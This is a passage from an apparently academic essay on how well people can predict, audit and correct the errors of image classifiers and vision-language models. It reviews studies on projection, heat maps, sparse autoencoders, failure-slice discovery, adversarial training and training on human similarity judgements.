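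This evidence is weak, though, because only two people did each version of the task for each of seven questions, and they were tested on the same question they had practised on. A follow-up paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), reports the same gains to two decimal places, so it almost certainly describes the same data and isn't an independent replication. It also reports that explanations of the model's answers, a separate kind of help, made no significant difference.

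The 2017 study also had some people practise on groups of 4 to 16 images for which the model had given the same answer. They guessed the model's answer correctly more often during practice (68.7% against 49.3%) but did worse on single images afterwards (41.6% against 51.1%). The researchers suggest that looking for what the images had in common distracted people from the details of each one.

People with feedback still predicted wrongly about a quarter of the time, and some of those errors were avoidable. A small neural network that used the model's scores for all 1,000 possible answers correctly predicted success or failure 81% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the network trained on about 81,000 examples and each person on 50.

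### Why people expect machines to find the same things hard

Without feedback, people often assume that what is hard for them is also hard for the machine. Economists call this projection. It affects what people expect of the machine on the next task and what they conclude from its mistakes.

Suppose a strong student gets 1% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong, while a weak student gets 20% and 70% wrong. If a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one wrong answer on an easy question should raise the probability that the student is weak to 95%, while one on a hard question should raise it to only 64%. Now suppose a strong AI system gets 10% of questions wrong and a weak one 40%, however hard people find them. Starting from the same even odds, one wrong answer raises the probability that the system is weak to 80%, whether the question was easy or hard.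 Someone who judges the system as if it were a student will therefore be too harsh after an error on an easy question and too lenient after an error on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux found this pattern with ChatGPT and mathematics questions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in economic decision problems when acting for a human user. Their average prediction was substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerned preferences rather than difficulty, but people again based their predictions of the machine on themselves.

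The closest thing to a visual example comes from a small study of children, *AI just keeps guessing* (2025). The children worked on ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and watched AI systems try the same ones. They expected the AI to succeed, partly because they found the puzzles easy and partly because they thought AI knew nearly everything. Its failures still surprised them after they had seen many. A child who had learned to expect failure would now need to revise that expectation, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of the benchmark.

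### Errors that people notice

Projection is only one reason why errors on easy cases hurt a system's reputation. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed each of 135 people the output of one of three invented classifiers that sorted sentences into descriptions of laptops and descriptions of jackets. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy to sort, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could be either. All three classifiers labelled the same 30 sentences and got eight wrong (73% accuracy), but they differed in which sentences they got wrong.

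| Where the errors fell | True accuracy | Labels that participants agreed with | Accuracy that participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Sentences nobody could sort | 73% | 86% | 78% |

Participants seem to have estimated the classifier's accuracy by counting the errors they noticed. Their estimates rose with the share of labels they agreed with, and those who saw easy errors did not lower their estimates by more than their own disagreements would justify. They noticed few errors on ambiguous sentences, because many gave the label the benefit of the doubt. Their explanations of the errors fit projection, since they blamed the vague wording and missing context that had troubled them too, but counting is a simpler account of their estimates.

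The experiment used text, and participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, but the result is still worrying for people who supervise vision models. A system whose errors fall on images that the supervisor also finds hard will look better to her than it is, and a system with obvious, silly errors may look worse than an equally accurate one.

### Whether easy errors make people rely on a system less

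Beliefs about a system matter for oversight mainly if they change how people use it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses in an experiment with 577 US adults. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

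Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether they got to use it, and they paid that price rather than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid what using the tool was worth to them.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). The researchers had expected a clear effect and recruited enough people to detect a gap of about five cents, so a smaller one may exist.

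Two other results suggest the opposite. Participants' stated expectations of AI dropped slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. However, the researchers looked for the second pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

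Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), unhelpful answers that did not resemble what a person would expect to hear significantly reduced users' trust and engagement, although they were no less informative than those that did.

One possible reason for the difference is that Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the tool's errors before the bidding. Someone who has just read the error rate has less need to guess it from how silly the mistakes looked. If that explanation is right, publishing a system's measured error rate would protect users from some effects of projection, though it would not tell them which image the system will get wrong next.

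### Where human difficulty is a fair guide

People's sense of what is hard predicts a model's errors to some extent. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in Nature by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, compared older and newer versions of several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and collected people's judgements of how hard the questions were. The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but they made some errors even on the easiest ones. The newer versions also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where the older ones had often avoided the question, and people who checked the answers frequently overlooked the errors.

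A person's sense of difficulty can rank questions usefully and still mislead her when she relies on it most. She will probably not check answers to questions that seem easy, and these models got some of those wrong.

Vision-language models also share some difficulties with people but not others. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) cites work in which the same spatial reasoning tasks were relatively hard for both models and people. It also lists tasks where models score near chance and people are nearly always right, including counting, judging whether two circles overlap, and saying which letter in a word has a circle around it. A supervisor would have no reason to check these answers unless she had already seen the model fail at such tasks.

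### Error patterns that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied what makes a system's errors easy to learn. They used the term error boundary for the line between inputs a system gets right and inputs it gets wrong. In their experiments, a simulated AI advised people on whether objects were defective. The AI's errors depended on features of the objects, such as shape and colour, and participants had to learn from feedback when to accept its advice and when to override it.

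People learned the AI's error boundary more easily when it was simple, such as when the errors all fell on red squares rather than on a long list of unrelated combinations. Consistency also helped, meaning that the AI was wrong on red squares every time rather than only some of the time. The boundary was harder to learn when the objects had more features to keep track of.

Errors are easier to catch when a model fails consistently. Suppose a system inspects 1,000 parts and gets 50 wrong, all of them red squares. If there are only 50 red squares, a supervisor who knows the pattern can catch every error by checking 50 parts. If there are 100 and the system fails on half, she has to check all 100. She is also less likely to discover the pattern, because the system gets half of the red squares right.

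Neither property requires the errors to resemble human ones. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people have no trouble predicting what it can do. They distinguish how well a system's abilities match people's prior expectations from how clearly people can see what those abilities are. A match helps people recognize the abilities from a few examples, but people can also learn them without a match if the pattern is obvious or they have enough experience. The experiment with the drawing tool may have found so little because the tool's errors followed as plain a pattern on easy diagrams as on hard ones.

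Strange errors can therefore still be predictable. The weakness of Go programs to ring-shaped groups was bizarre by human standards, but simple and consistent enough for a strong human player to learn to exploit.

### Whether vision-language models repeat their errors

Whether supervisors can learn to anticipate the failures of current models depends on whether those failures are simple and consistent. The best evidence on consistency comes from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K3, on pictures of a single spiral line with eight coloured dots on it. The models had to follow the line from the start and list the colours in order. The researchers then wound the spiral more tightly, keeping the line's length the same, so that neighbouring turns were closer together.

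| Observer | Loose spirals | Tight spirals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

A supervisor who judged by her own difficulty would foresee a small drop, which is the right direction and badly wrong in size.

Hong and colleagues ran each model three times on 300 spirals to find out whether the errors were random. Cohen's kappa between runs of the same model was between 0.64 and 0.96, so the runs mostly failed on the same pictures. Part of that agreement must come from pooling loose and tight spirals, since every run does worse on the tight ones. The wrong answers are better evidence that the errors weren't random. When two of a model's runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Eight colours can be arranged in 40,320 orders,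 so random errors would almost never match.

Most of the models also tended to follow the line correctly for a while and then jump outwards to a dot on the neighbouring turn. On tight spirals, the largest Qwen3-VL model had a 100% failure rate, and about 80% of its failures were jumps of this kind. Similar jumps between lines occurred on metro maps and in photographs of tangled cables. A person could learn in minutes not to trust the model where lines run close together.

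The rule doesn't transfer perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash failed on about half of the tight spirals, but rarely by making this jump. Turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised its accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 percentage points. A supervisor who had learned to distrust GPT-5.4 on such pictures would have to revise her expectations once reasoning mode was on.

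Other studies have found repeated errors of a different kind, in which a model's answer seems to come from something other than the picture in front of it:

- *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image after a model had begun to reason about it. In 80 cases, a large Qwen3-VL reasoning model was wrong both before and after the swap, and in 72 of them it made exactly the same mistake. Versions without the reasoning step made new mistakes more often.
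- *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed. Many models kept giving the answer that fitted the original.
- *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) describes a model that recognised a city as Beijing but rejected that answer because the picture also contained the Eiffel Tower.

These errors suggest that oddness is a more useful warning sign than difficulty. A person can easily see that the Eiffel Tower is in the wrong city, but she also notices that something is odd. If models often fall back on what is usual, people should check pictures that look unusual to them, even easy ones like the cow on the beach. This wouldn't help with cues too faint for people to see, or with shortcuts that mislead the model in ordinary-looking pictures.

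Even if a model repeats an error on the same picture, people may not be able to learn to anticipate it. A supervisor mostly deals with new pictures, and she can apply what she has learned only if the failures share a visible feature. The failures on the spirals and the illusions do, partly because researchers designed each set of pictures around one feature. Photographs from a hospital or a road vary in thousands of ways at once, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people find errors harder to learn as the number of relevant features grows.

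Supervisors in practice also get much less feedback than participants in experiments. Participants who practised on 50 images in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment saw roughly 21 failures, because the model failed about 42% of the time, and they were told about each one immediately. To see as many, the supervisor of a system that is 99% accurate would have to review about 2,100 images and find out the right answer for every one. Even with more evidence, people may learn slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that participants who watched AI agents at work never fully learned the agents' different strengths and weaknesses.

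No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2017 failure-prediction test with current vision-language models, which would show how much of this applies to them. Such a test should give people varied photographs and a model that is usually right. It should measure how many of the model's failures they predict, because a participant who always expected success would still have high accuracy.

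## Whether explanations and audits uncover the cues a model uses

In the fourth step of the argument that divergence weakens oversight, inspectors look for whatever would have misled a person and miss the cue the model used. This step fails if they have a tool that shows them the cue. Researchers have built several such tools and tested some of them on people, and the results depend heavily on the kind of cue.

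### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for the chosen label would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad does this for many noisy copies of the picture and averages the results. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM marks the broad regions whose activity in one of the network's deep layers raises the score.

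Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heat map with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures together with a classifier's answers and the heat maps, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps computed from the picture alone, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention.

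Each of the three tasks had two possible answers. In the first, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves, which laypeople can't do. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer in the last round.

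| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Simple pixel map | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, some maps clearly helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none did with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which pixels matter but not what about them matters. If the map highlights snow, the viewer has learned nearly everything she needs. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, she still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their length, shape or fur colour. Consistent with this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though three tasks are weak evidence for a general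 rule.

Developers often evaluate a heat map by deleting the pixels it highlights and measuring how far the classifier's score drops. Maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people than maps that did worse, and if anything were slightly less useful.

Heat maps can also make it harder for people to guess what mistake a classifier made. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Workers who saw heat maps were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those who didn't. In a second experiment, which used separate groups of workers and the same 200 photographs for both, the figures were 63% and 73%. Accuracy fell most when the classifier had confused things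 that look alike (66% with heat maps, 84% without) and when it had apparently relied on the scene (41% and 59%), for example by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when it had none.

The last figure seems to contradict the husky result, where a background cue was the easiest kind to learn, but it comes from only 18 photographs, and the tasks differed. Colin and colleagues' participants studied one classifier that repeatedly used the same background cue. Shen and Huang's workers saw unrelated mistakes by a classifier with 1,000 labels, with five maps at once for each photograph. The workers without maps also had an easy task, because the other four options were random labels that common sense can often rule out. So a heat map seems to help when a shortcut recurs and sits apart from the object, but it may distract people trying to explain a single failure.

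### Similar images

Other tools explain an answer with examples. Some rank training pictures by their influence on the answer, and others find pictures that the network represents in nearly the same way as the input.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested nearest-neighbour explanations with 149 people and a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball. For each photograph, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, and were then shown the classifier's actual label. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours in the network's representation.

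In the final round of 20 photographs, this group predicted 14.3 of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the others. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in each round, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

Seeing the neighbours also made people less accurate at labelling the photographs. Participants labelled about 98.9% correctly before they saw any neighbours and about 92.4% and 93.4% afterwards, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Accuracy on one photograph fell from 99% to 56%. In the last round, seeing neighbours therefore led people to make about 1.5 more correct predictions and about one fewer correct label in every 20. The study used photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so labelling accuracy would probably fall less on ordinary ones. But misleading neighbours are most likely where the classifier's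 categories differ from a person's, which is also where a supervisor most needs her own judgement to overrule the classifier.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Participants in these experiments knew there was something to find, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

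The researchers tested whether a model had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to pictures the model had put in other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the marked class. They treated a model as relying on the cue if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

When the tester knew which cue to look for, heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. A tester who doesn't know about the tag will probably inspect ordinary X-rays without one. On those, the faulty model's explanations were too similar to a normal model's to give a reliable warning. Heat maps also gave false positives, marking the planted cue in models that did not use it.

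The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its answers, and others also saw heat maps, influential training pictures or the results of concept tests. In a concept test, the auditor collects example pictures of something, such as stripes, and calculates whether shifting the network's internal activity towards the activity those pictures produce raises the score for a class. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the three tools helped people detect the faulty models. When people were warned, only the concept tests helped, and only with visible cues.

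Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations can't improve people's knowledge of a model's errors unless people already know something about the task. They distinguish the right answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. An explanation is computed from the model, so it can help people learn the model's answer, but whether the model is wrong also depends on the right answer, which the model doesn't contain. In their experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. An auditor could be misled in the same way by a heat map that covers a cow's body, which looks reassuring even if the classifier is responding to the texture of the hide and would label a leather sofa "cow".

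*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes Adebayo and colleagues' finding and claims that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts. It proposes a way to score explanation methods, but a method could score well because of differences between heat maps that an inspector would overlook. The claim is relevant to audits only if people can use those differences.

### Looking inside the network

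Other tools are meant to list the cues available to a network, regardless of the input image. One such tool examines a single unit, which is one of the many numbers the network computes as it processes an image. A program starts with random pixels and adjusts them to make the unit's value as high as possible. A person then looks at the resulting image and names what the unit detects.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how unreliable feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate a chosen part of a network, can be. The model metamers of Feather and colleagues give one reason for caution, since they show that an image optimized to produce the intended activity in a network can be meaningless to people. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, so a single label doesn't describe them.

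Sparse autoencoders are the current attempt to get around this. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, $e$. The autoencoder is a second, small network that converts $e$ into a longer list, $z$, and then rebuilds $e$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

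In its basic version, the function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make the rebuilt $\hat{e}$ as close as possible to $e$ while keeping nearly all entries of $z$ at zero. Each patch then becomes a sum of a few features from a large set. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept, such as "feather" or "wheel".

To name a feature, researchers usually look at the pictures in which it is strongest. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that an automatic score for how well such pictures belong together agreed well with people's judgements of 1,000 pairs of units. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a coherent set of pictures doesn't prove that the feature affects the model's answers. *Interpretable and Testable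 Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature's meaning as a hypothesis to test. For example, an auditor who thinks a feature means "grass" can turn it down inside the network and see whether the model stops labelling cows as cows.

It is also unclear how to measure whether people can understand a feature. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from language models that works as follows:

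1. A captioning model describes each patch of each picture in words.
2. For one feature, a language model reads the captions of five pictures in which the feature is strong, along with its strength in each patch, and proposes what the feature stands for.
3. A language model then reads that proposal and the captions of ten other pictures, five with the feature strong and five chosen at random, and predicts its strength in each patch.
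4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

The researchers checked this score in a study with people, then compared it with the usual measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds its input and how few features it uses at once. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. They argue that an autoencoder can meet all the standard technical conditions without its features matching human concepts. This is a particular problem if the network uses non-human cues, because even a perfect decomposition would then return those cues.

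The captions limit the new score too, because they contain what people tend to write about pictures. A feature that tracks a faint pattern in the pixels would score badly even if it strongly affected the model's answers, so an auditor who discarded low-scoring features as noise would discard it.

### Searching for groups of failures

An auditor can also look for the kinds of pictures a model gets wrong, without identifying the cues it uses. Slice discovery algorithms cluster a large set of labelled pictures by appearance and by whether the model was right, then return groups with many errors. A person looks at a group and describes what its pictures have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

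*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a model's failures are correct. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 pictures and described where an object detector did badly. The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors. The researchers collected pictures that fitted each description and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

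Descriptions that fitted the pictures well were no more likely to be true. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because of how the algorithms select pictures. Suppose a detector finds 80% of giraffes, whether or not there is a fence in front of them. Among 100 pictures with fences it will miss 20, and an algorithm that gathers errors may present those 20 as a group. Someone who sees only that group is likely to conclude that fences are the problem. To check, they would need to look at all the pictures with fences, including those the detector got right.

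The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three described the same pattern for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. For 30%, each described a different pattern.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a system that describes how two sets of images differ, such as those a model gets wrong and those it gets right. VisDiff captions a small sample from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. VisDiff then ranks the proposals by how well each one separates the two full sets, as measured by CLIP. On the hardest test pairs, where the researchers knew the true difference, the top proposal was right 61% of the time and one of the top five was right 80% of the time.

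When the researchers applied VisDiff to the errors of two ImageNet classifiers, the top descriptions concerned people and "humanized" objects. They checked this with a separate program that detects people and found that the classifiers, alone or combined, were 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on pictures with a person in them. The pattern is probably real, but it would fall far short of Johnson and colleagues' 20-point threshold, and it gives a supervisor little help in deciding which pictures to check.

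People can also look for errors without first describing a pattern. A label that changes between nearly identical video frames is suspicious, and so is a frame in which one model finds a construction worker and another finds none. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, gave ten people displays of both signals. These people found more errors, of more kinds, than ten others who had only a search language. But both signals depend on inconsistency, so they can miss a shortcut that two models share, because the models will agree and their answer may stay the same from frame to frame.

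### The vocabulary problem

With most of these tools, a person or a language model has to describe the cue in words, and the closest word may not fit. For example, the "animal" property in the network VGG-16 missed some animals and also responded to cages and mesh. An auditor who labeled it "animal" would expect it to respond to a lizard and would have no reason to test it on a fence.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this problem is general. People and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share usually differ on close inspection. Familiar names hide these differences and encourage researchers to see human concepts wherever they look. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining new words for machine concepts. If auditors gave VGG-16's property a made-up name, they would have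 to find out what it covers.

Researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model, and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word was meant to capture Gemma's own notion of a good answer. The researchers had Gemma rate its answers to many requests, then trained the word on pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers. When they used the word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. For a tiramisu recipe, the "good" answer was effusive and the opposite was a refusal. The word captured some of Gemma's preferences, though the difference in ratings was modest.

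To the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve, Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial images will probably persist and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. They have some support from evidence that more capable models don't steadily group images more as people do. Another objection to their proposal is that ordinary language is enough, because a sufficiently long description can capture any concept. They reply that people can't easily reason with a concept they have to spell out every time, as they would have to do with houses if the word "house" didn't exist. This matters less for an audit report than for conversation, because a report has room to say "responds to most furry animals, and also to cages and mesh".

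A harder objection is that naming a concept doesn't teach anyone what it means. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, and say that a new word succeeds only if the learner can grasp the concept. Their best example is a set of chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, which Kim and other researchers taught to four grandmasters, all world champions in some form of the game. Most inspectors don't have comparable expertise in a model's cues. The proposal also seems to fail for the most alien cues. Hewitt and colleagues' reply to the first objection relies on people being unable to reason about adversarial images. If that is so, nobody could learn to apply a word for the cue behind one.

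The method also has a practical limit, because users introduce a new word through a prompt and image classifiers don't take prompts. It might carry over to vision-language models, which do, but the experiments covered only text.

### Which cues an audit can reach

An audit is most likely to find a cue that occupies its own part of the picture, has an ordinary name and recurs across many pictures. Snow behind wolves is such a cue, and so is a hospital tag if the inspector's sample includes scans that carry it. Background blur is harder to find because it is spread across the picture and people rarely think of it as a cue. Texture is harder still because it lies on the object itself, so a heat map can look the same whether the model uses texture or shape.

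Auditors can still test for these cues by changing the picture and counting how often the label changes. Geirhos and colleagues tested for texture this way by putting elephant skin on a picture of a cat, and Adebayo and colleagues did the same by adding the tag. Auditors don't need a heat map or a judgement about what looks plausible, but they have to think of the change first, so the test works better for confirming a suspected cue than for finding one nobody has suspected.

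As Ilyas and colleagues argued, non-robust features mostly cannot be explained. Auditors can measure how much a model depends on such cues as a group, for instance by comparing it with a hardened classifier, without being able to identify any one of them. The same may be true of some cues in medical scans, such as those that let models recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. An audit can establish that the model has this information without helping a doctor tell which scans it will affect.

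## Making a model's categories more human

Once an audit finds a cue that people don't use, an engineer can change the model's training images, its training objective, the images it receives in use, or the representation it computes.

### Changing the training pictures

The obvious remedy for a cue like grass is a training set in which the cue no longer predicts the label, though someone has to know the cue first. Geirhos and colleagues repainted photographs so that texture no longer predicted the label, and Yang and colleagues generated new pictures to do the same for misleading objects, with some loss of general performance.

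Adversarial training doesn't need that knowledge. It is the usual way to harden a classifier, and Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, describe a standard recipe for small photographs:

1. For each training picture, an attack program looks for the change that most increases the network's loss. It may shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and it gets there in ten moves of 2 steps.
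2. The network trains on the altered picture with the original, correct label.
3. The program attacks the next batch from scratch, because the network has changed in the meantime.

In symbols, training looks for the adjustable numbers $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, as in the definition of a robust feature. Take the earlier example of a feature with a usefulness of 0.3 that the attacker can shift by 0.5. Ordinary training rewards putting weight on it. Here the attacker pushes its usefulness down to −0.2 before the network learns from the picture, so the same weight now increases the loss. Grass keeps its weight, because it is a robust cue.

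Each of the ten moves needs its own calculation through the network, so training takes roughly ten times as much computing. The hardened network is also less accurate on unaltered pictures, as Mouton and colleagues found with medical images. Redgrave and Czajka try to recover some accuracy by leaving unaltered the parts of a picture that a person or a trusted network has marked as important. In photographs of birds, for example, the attack may alter the background but not the bird. They report better accuracy on clean pictures with no loss of robustness. But the marking doesn't control which properties the network uses within the marked area. Some of the regained accuracy presumably comes from fragile cues on the bird's body, which are no easier for a supervisor to see than before.

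Hardening also makes a network somewhat more human, but *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) found that the improvement is mostly at the level of pixels. The researchers generated images that differed as much as possible from a reference picture while strongly activating the network's output for one class, then asked 25 people to sort them into 12 categories. When the images differed from the reference in their pixels, people recognised the hardened network's images more easily than an ordinary network's. When they differed in the network's deep layers, which mainly altered texture and pose, the hardened network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier, so the advantage shrank.

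### Training on human similarity judgements

Engineers can also reward a model for grouping things as people do. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) extends the re-weighting that Muttenthaler and colleagues tried in 2022 to retrain whole models. The work started with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

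1. They took SigLIP, which had learned from captioned images, and fitted a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ that convert its representation $x$ of a picture into $x' = Wx + b$. They fitted these to estimates of how divided people would be about each set of three, and not only to the answers. SigLIP's agreement with human choices rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, close to the limit of 66.67% that people's own disagreements impose.
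2. The converted SigLIP then served as a teacher. The researchers used it to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each set, they calculated how likely the teacher was to treat each pair as the most alike.
3. They trained other models further until their probabilities came close to the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

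If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of a model's representations of pictures $a$ and $b$, the probability that it treats them as the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

$$q_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the choice. The last stage minimises the sum of $p \log (p/q)$ over the three pairs, where $p$ is the teacher's probability. This sum is zero when the two agree.

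The first stage alone takes little compute because it changes the representation without changing the model's weights. But a matrix $W$ fitted to broad human judgements may distort fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps $W$ close to a uniform scaling.

To test the retrained models, researchers collected new answers from 473 people on three kinds of odd-one-out question. The table shows how often the models matched the majority's choice, with the range across models.

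| The three pictures | One person against the others | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| One category | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The gains were largest for broad distinctions, where a standard image classifier had scored 36.1%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. It had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, but after retraining it represented them as similar to other animals. The retrained models scored above the human figure in the first row because a model can match the majority more often than a typical person does.

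The models' uncertainty also became more human. On the broad questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. That could help a supervisor, because the model would tend to be unsure in the cases where she hesitates.

Unlike adversarial training, this method mostly improved accuracy. When the models had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, they did better in 32 of 40 cases, and accuracy on a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The method needs millions of human answers, and models can pick up the flaws in them. The researchers note that similarity judgements may differ between cultures and contain contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable. They also tested how the models group pictures, but not which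 cues the models use to label them, so a model could place cows next to other animals and still need grass to recognise a cow.

### Changing the input

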